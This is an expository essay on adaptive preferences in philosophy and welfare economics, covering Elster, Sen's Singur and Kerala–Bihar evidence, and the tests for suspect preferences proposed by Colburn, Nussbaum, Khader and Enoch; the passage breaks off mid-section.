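# Adaptive Preferences and the Problem of Estimating What People Would Want Under Other Institutions

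## What are adaptive preferences, and why do they make people's wants hard to interpret?

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to her options, usually by ceasing to want what she cannot have. The idea matters in moral philosophy and welfare economics because both fields use people's wants to judge what is good for them, and those judgments go wrong if people reduce their wants to fit bad circumstances. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its usual form in an essay for Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

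Suppose law and custom bar a woman from paid work, and she tells an interviewer that she would not like a job. We can ask whether the ban harms her and whether she would want a job if work were open to her. These questions can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse. The ban might harm her even if she would never take a job, for example because her husband knows she could not support herself if she left him.

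Her "no" could also have come about in several ways, and the interviewer would write down the same word in each case. Perhaps the work never appealed to her and she would turn it down anywhere. Perhaps she wanted a job badly at sixteen and the wish faded because it hurt to keep it. She may be afraid of who will hear her answer. Or she may have correctly worked out that a woman with a job in her town suffers for it in other ways. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, uses the term more broadly than Elster does, for cases where people perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation or content themselves with it. She also takes seriously the worry that some supposed cases are sensible responses to bad conditions.

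Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose. The woman's behaviour can't settle what the interview leaves open, because a choice shows only how a person ranks the options she had, and paid work was not among hers. Her willingness to pay can't settle it either. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) describes how cost-benefit analysts measure welfare by preference satisfaction and infer preferences from willingness to pay. An analyst who asks this woman what she would pay for the right to work may well record zero, and the analysis would then count the ban as costing her nothing.

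### Why anyone starts from wants

Preference-based welfare is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference counts as satisfied if what the person prefers occurs, whether or not she feels anything when it does. A mother who wants her emigrant son to prosper has what she wants if he prospers, even if she never hears about it.

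The view is attractive partly for moral reasons. In his chapter of the Sen and Williams volume, the economist John Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the final criterion for what is good or bad for someone can only be that person's own wants. The view also spares a government from having to adopt an official theory of the good life. Harsanyi rejected the rival theory that welfare consists of mental states of "intrinsic worth", such as those involved in art or philosophy, partly because nobody had said clearly how to tell which states qualify. Officials who go by people's wants don't have to settle that question. Economists like the view because it keeps, or appears to keep, their own values out of the calculation. Liberals like it because the alternative is for somebody to tell the woman what is good for her over her objection.

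Few philosophers now defend the simplest form of the view that welfare is preference satisfaction. Hausman and McPherson point out that people often prefer things for reasons other than their own benefit, and that false beliefs lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, though they still treat preferences as good but fallible evidence of welfare. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) replies that treating preferences as evidence does not yet fully solve the problem. Preferences are good evidence to the extent that people seek their own benefit and judge it well, and adaptation gives a reason to doubt their judgment.

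Harsanyi's own solution was to distinguish a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This handles mistakes well, but it is less clear that it handles the woman's case, because she may know exactly what a job involves and have made no error of logic. Similarly, a fox who wrongly believes that some grapes are sour can find out by tasting one, but if he has stopped caring for grapes, it is hard to say what fact he is missing.

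### Elster's fox

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. Elster objects that a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since he does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he was sure he could not have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them from him.

Elster's essay also proposes a mechanism. People find it hard to live with many wants they cannot possibly satisfy, so they look for relief. Elster draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash, and describes a causal process that goes on "behind my back". A drive, rather than a decision, makes the person stop wanting the thing. Elster thinks the process leaves traces. It tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than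 they could get, and it usually works by lowering their opinion of what they cannot have. His example is a man in a less than perfect marriage who dwells on the defects of the wise and beautiful women who rejected him.

The same man could instead work at appreciating the good points of the woman who accepted him. Elster calls this character planning, and he finds it in the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. The person notices that he is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately changes his wants so that he can satisfy more of them. Either process may leave him content, but he chooses the change only in character planning. On Elster's account, a woman who thinks her situation through and trains herself to value the life she has may keep her autonomy, while a woman whose wish for a job faded without her noticing does not, even if they give an interviewer identical answers. Critics have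 questioned whether awareness can matter this much. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster doesn't adequately explain why.

Elster also separates adaptation from learning. If the woman takes a job for a year and discovers that she hates it, she has learned something, and her new preference should last even if her options change. An adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change back. Elster discusses a farm labourer who prefers the country while he lives there but would come to prefer the city if he moved. If moving back would restore his old preference, each preference reflects only where he lives, and a planner can't use either to decide where he ought to live. Reversal is a useful but imperfect sign of adaptation, since addiction also changes people's preferences and is sometimes irreversible.

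Precommitment looks like adaptation from outside because, again, the person wants only what she can have. The difference lies in which came first. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, so that an existing preference leads them to narrow their options. In adaptation the narrow options come first and produce the preference. A woman who enters a convent knowing that its rule forbids paid employment has precommitted herself, and her lack of interest in jobs is no cause for suspicion, or at least not for this suspicion. (Elster adds that the preference behind a precommitment may later come to depend on the restriction, which makes real marriages harder to classify.)

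Finally, wishful thinking changes how a person perceives her situation, while adaptation changes how she values it. By this standard, the fox is an awkward example of adaptation, because, as Elster notes, in the French version of the fable the fox thinks the grapes are too green, which is a mistaken perception.

### Was she free to do otherwise?

All these distinctions depend on how a want came about, which an outsider can seldom observe. Elster admits that he has no definition of an autonomous want, but he offers a way to rule out one kind of non-autonomous want. His test depends on what the person was free to do, which is a simpler question than whether she was free to want something else. If she wants to do a thing, is free to do it, is also free not to do it, and knows all this, then her want did not come from adapting to a lack of alternatives, though other disreputable influences might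 have shaped it.

A woman who stays at home while jobs are open to her passes this test. A woman banned from working fails it, but that doesn't show that her preference is adaptive, because she might have stayed at home anyway. The test can therefore show only that a preference is not adaptive, and it leaves doubt about the people with the fewest options, whose wants raised the problem in the first place.

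Elster offers two further kinds of evidence. The first is what else she wants. If she freely says that she wants to travel, vote and divorce, though she can do none of these, then resignation is evidently not her general habit, and her "no" about work deserves more trust. The second is a condition on how preferences change, which Elster proposes "quite tentatively". If a person's preferences are autonomous, then for any alternatives x and y, she should not strictly prefer x to y when her set of available options is S₁ and strictly prefer y to x when it is S₂. A strict preference may still become indifference when both alternatives become unavailable, since fine distinctions among unavailable things serve no purpose.

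In his example, a free civilian would rather remain one than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once in the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being a free civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. His ranking of guard and prisoner has reversed, though losing the option of being a civilian gives him no reason to reverse it. Applying the condition requires knowing a person's preferences under both sets of options, and the woman has lived under only one.

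### The circle

The difficulty is larger than one interview. Institutions, meaning the laws, markets, family arrangements, schools and social norms that set people's options and upbringing, work on everybody at once. Anyone who tries to correct for their influence is liable to go round in a circle:

1. People's present wants are suspect, because present conditions helped to form them.
2. So the inquirer asks what people would want in better conditions.
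3. The evidence for an answer comes from people whom present conditions formed.
4. To call the other conditions "better", the inquirer already needs a standard of what is good for people, and people's wants were supposed to supply it.

Changing people's conditions and watching what happens could produce results that are hard to interpret, as a finding discussed by Elster suggests. Samuel Stouffer's wartime research on American soldiers, published in 1949, found more frustration over promotion in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton's explanation was that frequent promotion had led to excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the soldiers may instead have been released from adaptive preferences, because they let themselves want promotion once it became a real possibility. If the government lifted the ban on women's work and women then reported less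 satisfaction with their lives, Merton's explanation would be that their expectations had become inflated. Elster's would be that they had started to want something they had earlier given up on, and that their previous contentment had been misleading.

For the fourth step, Elster uses a stylised version of the Industrial Revolution, in which x is pre-industrial society, y is early industrial society, and z is a society in which the benefits of industry are larger or reach more people. By the preferences people had before industrialisation, x is the best of the three. Industrial life then changes their preferences, and by the new ones z is better than y and y is better than x. Uᵢ is person i's utility under the old preferences, and Vᵢ is her utility under the new ones. Elster also assumes that ΣUᵢ(x) > ΣVᵢ(y), which means that total satisfaction has fallen because wants have grown faster than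 the means of satisfying them, although nobody wishes to go back.

A utilitarian who works only with rankings cannot say whether the change was good, since the old preferences favour x over y and the new ones favour y over x. One who adds up amounts of satisfaction has to recommend x. Elster finds that unacceptable because he thinks people's release from adaptive preferences can be worth some frustration. He may be right, but he is ranking the autonomy of wants above their satisfaction, and that ranking did not come from either population's wants. He also concedes that if the frustration came from irrational expectations, a utilitarian could discount it and might avoid having to recommend x.

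Harsanyi's true preferences may not escape the fourth step either. McQuillin and Sugden claim that "complete information" is itself an "inescapably normative" notion. Fumagalli sets out this objection, among others, before defending a more modest version of the view.

An authority that judges itself by how satisfied people are can also raise its score without improving anyone's life. Wireheading means raising measured success by tampering with the measure or the person measured, without achieving what the measure stood for. For example, a ministry responsible for public contentment might put a tranquilliser in the water to improve its survey results. Preference manipulation means changing what people want in an illegitimate way, for instance so that their wants become easier to satisfy. A ministry with too few jobs to go round might have schools teach girls that paid work is shameful. Adaptation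 can produce the same contented answers without anyone planning it, because people adjust their own wants to get relief.

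## What did Amartya Sen object to in judging welfare by preferences?

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen came to adaptation through the study of poverty and famine. While Elster worried that a want might not be a person's own, Sen worried that economists measure well-being by the wants and feelings of people who have long had very little. He developed his case in the essay "Rational Fools" (1977) and in the books *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) and *Development as Freedom* (1999). He made three independent objections. First, a person's choices may not show what is good for her. Second, her happiness and desires may not reflect her physical condition. Third, people who have been deprived for years scale down what they want, so a measure of satisfied wants makes them look better off than they are.

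Part of the trouble is that economists use "utility" for several things. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures given at Cambridge, counts three definitions: pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, and choice. He adds that an economist can treat utility as the thing worth having, or can use it only to rank other things, such as bundles of goods. These uses can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a woman has bundle X₁ in the first year and X₂ in the second. She ranks X₂ above X₁ in both years, but in the second year she gets less satisfaction from any given bundle. If U₁ and U₂ are her satisfaction in the two years, it may be that

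U₁(X₂) > U₁(X₁) > U₂(X₂) > U₂(X₁).

She is better off in the second year by her own ranking, because she now has the bundle she prefers, but worse off by her satisfaction, because U₁(X₁) is greater than U₂(X₂).

### Choice and commitment

In "Rational Fools", Sen objects to inferring a person's welfare from her choices. If an economist defines a person's utility as whatever her choices maximise, then she pursues her own interest by definition, even when she gives away her dinner. Sen thought this left the idea of self-interest without content, and he separated two motives that the definition fails to distinguish. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and your own welfare improves when the torture ends. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment.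 A person acting from commitment may choose an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another she could have chosen.

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, a paper about how households divide food, work and authority, Sen (1987) distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her pursuit of all her goals, whether or not they concern her own life. A mother who eats last so that her sons can eat more may succeed as an agent while she goes hungry. Even if her choice is well informed, consistent and free of any adaptation, it won't show an observer what is good for her.

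The paper also responds to some writers on India who had reported that a typical rural woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer in terms of her family's welfare. They concluded that the idea of personal welfare might not apply in such a society. Sen accepts that the problem of perception is real but rejects the conclusion. Perceptions vary within these societies and change when women take paid work or enter politics. A woman who never considers her own interest is also less likely to challenge an unequal division of food and medicine, and undernourishment harms her whether or not she has a view about her welfare.

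Someone who judges welfare by preferences can answer much of Sen's objection from commitment by counting only the preferences people have about their own lives, but this doesn't answer his other two objections.

### The contented invalid

Sen asks his Cambridge audience to consider a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen agrees that the man's happiness is worth something, but denies that happiness is the only thing that counts, since a man's standard of living can't be high if his life is full of deprivation.

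In *Commodities and Capabilities* he calls this fault physical-condition neglect and pairs it with valuation neglect. A measure of happiness or desire can miss both the state of a person's body and her own considered judgment of her life. In the lectures he sees nothing puzzling in someone who still values a thing she lacks but has learned to be happy without it. Desire is closer to valuing than happiness is, but Sen thinks that valuing normally comes first. "I desire it because I value it" makes sense as an explanation, while "I value it because I desire it" usually doesn't. He makes an exception for activities in which desire plays a part, such as satisfying curiosity or making love. So the contented invalid might say that health matters and that he has stopped hoping for it, but a happiness survey would record only his contentment.

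A committed hedonist can reply that the man is doing well, apart from whatever pain his illness causes him. Sen does not prove this wrong, but relies on most people finding it hard to believe. The objection also has less force against measuring welfare by desire than by happiness. If the invalid still badly wants to be well, a theory that counts satisfied desires treats his illness as a loss. It would fail to do so only if he had stopped wanting health, or wanted it much less than before, which is the subject of Sen's third objection.

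### Desires cut to fit

*On Ethics and Economics* lists people who may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, including the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife. *Development as Freedom* adds that they may adjust their desires to what little they think feasible. According to Sen, this can happen because they have grown used to inequality, know of no alternative, have no hope of improvement, or accept the established order as legitimate. Wanting less then makes sense because it spares them constant disappointment.

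Sen's objection is strongest against measures that add up or compare amounts of satisfaction. Suppose a ministry scores each citizen by the share of her wants that she satisfies. A prosperous man wants twenty things and has fifteen. A destitute woman has given up on all but four things and has three of them. Both score 75 per cent, so a ministry that aims at equal scores has no reason to move anything from him to her. Her wants have become fewer and weaker, but she may still rank her options just as he would, and take a second meal or a dry room if someone offered it. Elster's fox would no longer choose the grapes, so his case is a problem for rankings too.

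Sen also has a different process in mind from Elster's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describe preferences formed through lifelong habituation. Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes, a person with such preferences may never have wanted what she lacks. Or she may have seen her prospects clearly and deliberately lowered her hopes, which Elster would class as character planning and not object to. Sen does not need to distinguish these cases, because the measure understates her deprivation in all of them.

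Adaptation can also worsen the deprivation it hides. Sen starts from John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. The division depends partly on how each would fare if cooperation broke down, so a wife who could not support herself alone tends to get less. Sen adds that a person also tends to get less if she places little value on her own well-being, or if her family thinks she contributes little, as it may when her work is unpaid cooking and childcare. A woman who has learned to ask for less may therefore get less and appear content with it.

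### Widows and widowers in Singur

Sen's best-known evidence, which he discusses in *Commodities and Capabilities*, comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as "ill" or in "indifferent" health, compared with about 2.5 per cent of the widows.

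Sen does not conclude that the widows were healthier. Widows in such communities were, he thought, especially likely to go short of food and medical care, so he took their answers as a sign that they had come to accept a bad condition as normal. But the survey asked about health, and it did not ask what anyone wanted. At least three different things could lie behind a widow's answer:

- **Adapted desire.** She knows that she is unwell and no longer much wants to be better.
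- **Adapted reporting.** She feels as bad as a widower does and wants relief as much, but she uses a harsher standard for what counts as "indifferent" health.
- **Ignorance of her own health.** She has a disease that she cannot detect, or takes its symptoms for a normal part of ageing.

Only the first would be an adaptive preference. Health economists have a simple formal description of the second, which *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* sets out. Each person has some true level of health h and a threshold t below which she describes her health as poor. If h is 4 for both a widow and a widower, but her threshold is 3 and his is 5, she will call her health good and he will call his poor. She may still want a doctor as much as he does.

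The amount of illness a survey records also depends on who answers. In India's later national surveys, the head of the household usually answers for everyone in it. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found that the odds of a recorded ailment were about 1.7 times higher when people answered for themselves. If relatives answered for some of the Singur widows, that would explain part of why so little poor health was reported for them. It could hardly be the main cause, though, because the odds of reporting poor health were more than thirty times higher for widowers than for widows.

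Sen's reading also depends on the widows having been in poor health, which later physical measurements only partly support. Jensen (2005), in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, surveyed 1,477 households in five states and territories in 2002 and recorded people's body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Spending per head was 20 to 25 per cent lower for widows than for non-widows. In the higher castes, which tend to place more restrictions on widows, widows had an average index of 19.4, compared with 20.6 for non-widows. In the scheduled castes and tribes, the most disadvantaged groups, widows were no thinner than non-widows. These results show that widowhood is a poor substitute for a measurement of health, though they can't establish how the widows of Singur compared with the widowers in 1944. Jensen also warns that the women who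 become widows may have differed from the others beforehand.

### Kerala and Bihar

Sen (2002) makes a similar argument about whole populations in *Health*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial. The southern state of Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young and the highest life expectancy in India, about 74, but it also had by far the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with low life expectancy and very poor schools and clinics, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported more illness than Keralans for the same diseases. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three places and the United States the sickest.

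Sen's explanation is that people with education and medical care learn to recognise treatable conditions that others take to be natural. This is mostly a claim about ignorance. He grants that patients know things about their own sensations that no doctor can observe, but he thinks it can be "extremely misleading" to rely on their view when judging health care.

The pattern has lasted. Srinivasan and colleagues compared national surveys from 1973–74 and 2014 and found Kerala at the top both times and Bihar well below the national average. Mukherjee (2024) found in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar* that Bihar and Assam reported the least illness in the 2017–18 survey.

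Sen may not have explained the pattern correctly. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, tested the idea on individuals. If disadvantaged people fail to notice or report illness, then Indians with little schooling should report less of it than educated Indians, or at least no more. But in national surveys from 1995 to 2004, people with no formal education were about two and a half times as likely as those with education beyond secondary school to report having been sick in the previous fifteen days. In the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people, Srinivasan and colleagues likewise found that the odds of reporting a recent ailment were 41 per cent lower for the most educated group than for people with no schooling.

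This counts heavily against the simple claim that poorly educated Indians don't perceive or mention their illnesses, but it doesn't show that they report all of them. Suppose that 40 in every 100 uneducated people are ill and half of those say so, while 12 in every 100 educated people are ill and all of them say so. The uneducated report more illness, 20 cases against 12, even though the survey misses half of their cases. To find the missing half, researchers need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on what people say.

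The gap between the states also remained after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, schooling, household spending, religion and caste group. The odds of reporting an ailment in Bihar were still less than a third of those in Kerala, so where people live evidently matters in addition to their own schooling. Perhaps Biharis see fewer doctors who might tell them they are ill, or have neighbours with the same untreated complaints, which would support Sen. But Kerala may also have more chronic disease, because people there survive long enough to get it, and the study's broad age bands would not fully remove that difference.

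In the same study, the odds of people over sixty rating their own health as poor were only about 28 per cent lower in Bihar than in Kerala, a much smaller gap than the one for recent ailments. This fits Sen's explanation rather well, because people may need a diagnosis to name a disease but not to say that they feel unwell. The two questions went to different age groups, though, so the contrast is only suggestive. The household spending results also slightly support Sen, since people in the richest fifth were about two percentage points more likely to report an ailment than people in the poorest fifth. Srinivasan and colleagues call their results tentative, which seems right given that the results for schooling and spending point in opposite directions.

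A more direct method is to medically examine the people who answer the survey. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri 2018) compared what Indians reported with diagnostic tests for hypertension and lung disease, and found that self-reports substantially understated both. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who has never had it measured can't report it, however much she wants to be healthy. The finding is therefore good evidence that people don't know they are ill, but little evidence that they have resigned themselves to illness.

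Self-reports can still be useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a review by Idler and Benyamini (1997) in which people's ratings of their own health usually helped to predict who would die, even alongside other information. Such ratings can be informative when comparing neighbours but misleading when comparing Bihar with Kerala. The Indian evidence supports Sen's warning about comparisons of the second kind. It gives much weaker support to his claim about desire, because the surveys recorded ailments and health ratings, and a count of ailments can be too low for reasons unrelated to what people want.

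### Measuring what people can do

Sen's alternative is to look at people's lives directly. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* quotes his short definition of functionings as the living conditions that people can or cannot achieve, and of capabilities as their ability to achieve them. Functionings include being well nourished, being able to read, taking part in the life of the community and appearing in public without shame. A capability is a person's real freedom to do and be things that she has reason to value. Sen's standard example is a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both are undernourished, but only the one who fasts could have eaten.

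A cost-benefit analyst may count the ban on women's work as no loss to the woman. Someone who measures capabilities can count it as a loss because she lacks an option other people have, whatever she says about the ban and whether or not she would ever use the option. This doesn't require working out what she would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere.

Researchers using this approach also look at different data, such as lifespans, nutrition, illness and schooling. In one of Sen's examples, from the 1980s, Africa had 102 women for every 100 men, while India had 93. With the African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. A satisfaction survey could not have detected this loss, because it could not have included the women who had died.

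Such figures mostly record functionings. It is much harder to observe whether someone could have lived differently. For example, a researcher who finds that a woman is thin still has to find out whether she had food and declined it. Frontline also reports that sympathetic readers, such as the philosopher G. A. Cohen, complained that Sen used "capabilities" in more than one sense, sometimes to mean what people actually attain.

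A harder problem is how to combine the measurements. Sen begins with what he calls a dominance ordering: one life has a higher standard than another if it has more of at least one valuable thing and no less of any other. Suppose that people in district A live to 70 on average and have eight years of schooling, while those in B live to 65 and have six. A does better whatever importance anyone gives to schooling. But if people in C live to 75 and have four years of schooling, dominance can't rank C against A, and someone has to decide how much schooling is worth a year of life. If the weights come from people's present desires, adaptation may come back in with them. If they come from an expert, he may be imposing his own values. (Nussbaum went on to propose a fixed list of central capabilities, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public reasoning.)

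### Who decides what there is reason to value?

The economist Robert Sugden pressed this point in a 1993 review of Sen's work and again in a 2006 essay comparing Sen with John Stuart Mill. Sen judges opportunities by what people have reason to value, and Sugden asked who decides what that is. If the answer can differ from what people desire, he argued, planners could use the theory to override people for their own good. Sugden proposed instead valuing the opportunity to get whatever a person might turn out to want, whether or not she has good reason to want it.

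Sen replied that asking people for reasons does not mean having someone else reason for them. A person can examine her own wants, and others can argue with her, without anyone gaining a right to coerce her. His earlier work supports this reading. In the lectures, he treats valuing as something people do for themselves, on reflection, and in the paper on households he expects social change and politics to make people face such questions.

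The reply is convincing when a policy opens an option. If the government lifts the ban on women's work, the woman can still stay at home, so nobody has overridden her. The reply is less convincing when one person's option uses up money that could have paid for another's. A ministry that can afford either clinics or schools must weigh health against education for everyone at once, and some people will get the one they valued less, however open the debate.

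Sugden's alternative has difficulties here too. If an opportunity matters because someone might want it, then a tenth brand of soap and a first chance of paid work are both opportunities. To treat the job as the greater loss, Sugden needs a way to tell which options matter more. He could use people's actual desires, but the woman has told the interviewer that she doesn't want a job.

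## Which adapted preferences should be distrusted?

Everyone gives up some wants because they can't be satisfied, and this usually does no harm. Martha Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that children who want to fly like birds eventually drop the wish and are probably better off for it. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) describes a teenager who wants above all to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, takes up philosophy and in time comes to prefer it. Nobody would overrule her preference. If some adapted preferences are bad evidence of what is good for people, they must differ from hers in some way.

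Philosophers have proposed several tests, which we can compare by applying each to the same two people. One is the woman whom law and custom bar from paid work and who says she doesn't want it. The other is a man who lost the use of his legs in a road accident at thirty. For a year he wanted above all to walk again. Ten years later he has a job and a family, plays on a wheelchair basketball team, and says he would turn down an operation to restore the use of his legs. Many people would distrust the woman's answer more than the man's, and anyone who proposes a test that reverses this should give a good reason.

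Some preferences that look adapted have not changed. Suppose Enoch's teenager originally ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third. If she still prefers philosophy to law once composing is out of reach, her ranking is the same. Enoch would call her preference adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, so that she would choose it even if she had the talent to compose. He also excludes cases where an obstacle only makes an option more burdensome, as when a woman who would like a job stays at home because men in her town harass women who work.

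People's happiness can adapt to a condition without their preferences changing. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton for the finding that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people with temporary ones, but would still rather live without the bag. The man in the wheelchair is different because his preference has also changed.

### Hidden causes and second thoughts

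Procedural tests assess a preference by how a person came to have it, or how she regards it now, rather than by its content. Elster thought adaptation was suspect because it happens without the person noticing. Ben Colburn replies in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that this can't be all that is wrong with it, since most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food. He proposes a narrower fault, covert influence, in which the true explanation of a person's preference is hidden from her and would stop being the explanation if she saw it.

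Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and at the interval the audience wants ice cream and assumes this is because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they will either find their own reason for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they no longer believe their original explanation. Similarly, the fox can't keep thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Colburn thinks autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and that a person under covert influence has not decided for herself. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less knows why she wants less, so she passes Colburn's test.

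Whether the woman's preference passes depends on her past. If she wanted a job at sixteen and the longing faded because it hurt, without her noticing, the influence was probably covert. But if her mother raised her to keep house, and she knows this and tells the interviewer so with some pride, her preference passes, because her upbringing still explains it after she has acknowledged it. So would the preferences of many people deprived from birth, the people Sen worried about most. Colburn says that freedom from covert influence is only a necessary condition for deciding for oneself, so he could add others.

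The man's preference might be more suspect than the proud housewife's. If he says that he learned to want a different life because he couldn't have his old one, nothing about the change is hidden. But his contentment may depend partly on having forgotten how much he loved walking in the hills, and he might lose it if a friend reminded him.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way, and it is easy to think of cases that support him. Suppose a boy takes up the violin to please his father but believes that he simply likes it. He would have quit if he had seen his motive. At forty he plays every evening with great pleasure, and it is hard to see why the covert beginning should count against his playing now. Colburn could answer that the explanation has changed because the man now plays out of love for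 it. But a woman who has kept house for twenty years might also say that she now does it because she loves it.

Another procedural test is whether a person endorses her preference on reflection. In the version based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a desire is fully someone's own if she also wants to have it and to act on it. The man passes easily, and the test has the advantage that nobody has to tell him what a good life is.

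The endorsement test gives stranger results for people under oppression. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman who grows up believing that she must obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't. The hatred is foreign to her by this test, and the wish to be obedient is really hers. Yet Friedman thinks, plausibly, that the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on the hatred. Colburn adds that her wish to be obedient could itself be an adaptation to a society with few opportunities for independent women.

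In Enoch's example, a woman in a very conservative society starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs, and she approves of this without reservation. Her preference passes the endorsement test, but Enoch thinks her wholehearted approval makes her less autonomous. A follower of Frankfurt could reply that her autonomy is intact, whatever else is wrong, because no part of her objects. Enoch calls this conclusion unpleasant and would accept it only if he had no alternative.

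Supporters of procedural tests know about these cases. Martin (2024) explains in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* that they want a test that is neutral about what people should want, because otherwise philosophers may impose their own idea of a good life, dismiss women who choose traditional roles and give officials an excuse for coercion. These worries are serious, but a woman who has no regrets about the work she is barred from doing, knows why she has none and approves of her own attitude will pass any test of this kind, however the ban has affected her.

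### Health, work and other things people need

Substantive tests judge a preference by its content. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and control over one's environment. She thinks governments should guarantee everyone a minimum level of each, and that a person's contentment without one does not excuse its absence. She describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. By Nussbaum's test, they were badly off even before they made these demands, because health is on her list.

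The right to seek work on equal terms with others is also on the list, so the ban wrongs the woman even if she would never use the right. Nobody therefore has to contradict her if she says she doesn't want a job, but if she says the law should keep women out of jobs, Nussbaum gives that preference no weight.

The man who can't walk is harder to classify. Bodily integrity on Nussbaum's list includes being able to move freely from place to place. If this means walking, he lacks a central capability, and his satisfaction doesn't make up for it. If it means getting where he wants to go, a city with ramps and lifts can provide it. Whether his contentment hides a problem depends largely on the choice between these readings.

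Khader's definition, from her 2011 book on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, is about the person's preference as well as her situation. A preference is adaptive in her sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that are bad for basic flourishing.
3. We would expect her to change it if she examined it critically and lived in better conditions.

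Khader wants people from different cultures to work out together what basic flourishing includes, and she wants the result to be modest enough for most of them to accept.

Without the condition about expected change, almost any unusual and risky way of life would be suspect if the person came from somewhere poor. A monk who grew up in a poor district and fasts until he is ill may meet the other two conditions. But if he would go on fasting in a comfortable monastery, his preference is not adaptive, and an aid worker should not treat it as a symptom of poverty.

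But the condition is a counterfactual claim. To apply it to the woman, an aid worker has to predict whether she would want a job if jobs were open to her, which is part of what made her interview hard to interpret. The worker can't then use her adaptive preference as evidence that she would want a job, because the worker already relied on that prediction to classify the preference as adaptive.

Khader bases such predictions on the claim that people tend to seek their basic flourishing when they are able to. The claim is quite convincing about food, because few people who can eat choose to starve. It is less convincing about paid work, since people with money and plenty of options differ about whether they want a job. Not wanting a job may be compatible with basic flourishing, unless, for example, it means the woman goes hungry or can't leave a violent husband.

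Khader's condition also combines better circumstances with critical discussion, which could have different effects. If a charity invites the woman to weekly meetings and, after a year, she wants a job, the meetings may have revived an old wish or given her a new one. The same question arises for the Andhra Pradesh programme, though it is less pressing there because the demand was for clean water.

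Enoch rejects the idea that the content of a preference decides whether it is autonomous. Suppose a man wants something bad, and other people unjustly manipulate him into wanting something good. His new preference doesn't seem to be his own, even though its content is good. Or suppose a woman goes hungry for her husband's sake purely out of love, in a place where wives aren't expected to. Enoch doubts that this is a failure of autonomy, though it is hardly ideal. Khader and Nussbaum can accept both points, because they are mainly asking whether a person is badly off, and the woman is hungry whatever her reasons.

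### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch himself argues that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions shaped it, meaning conditions that violated the rights of the person who has it. If the fox is indifferent to the grapes because they grow too high to reach, his indifference may be irrational, but injustice did not produce it. Now suppose the fox had a right to the grapes and could easily reach them until Aesop took them away. If the fox then stops wanting them, his indifference is not autonomous.

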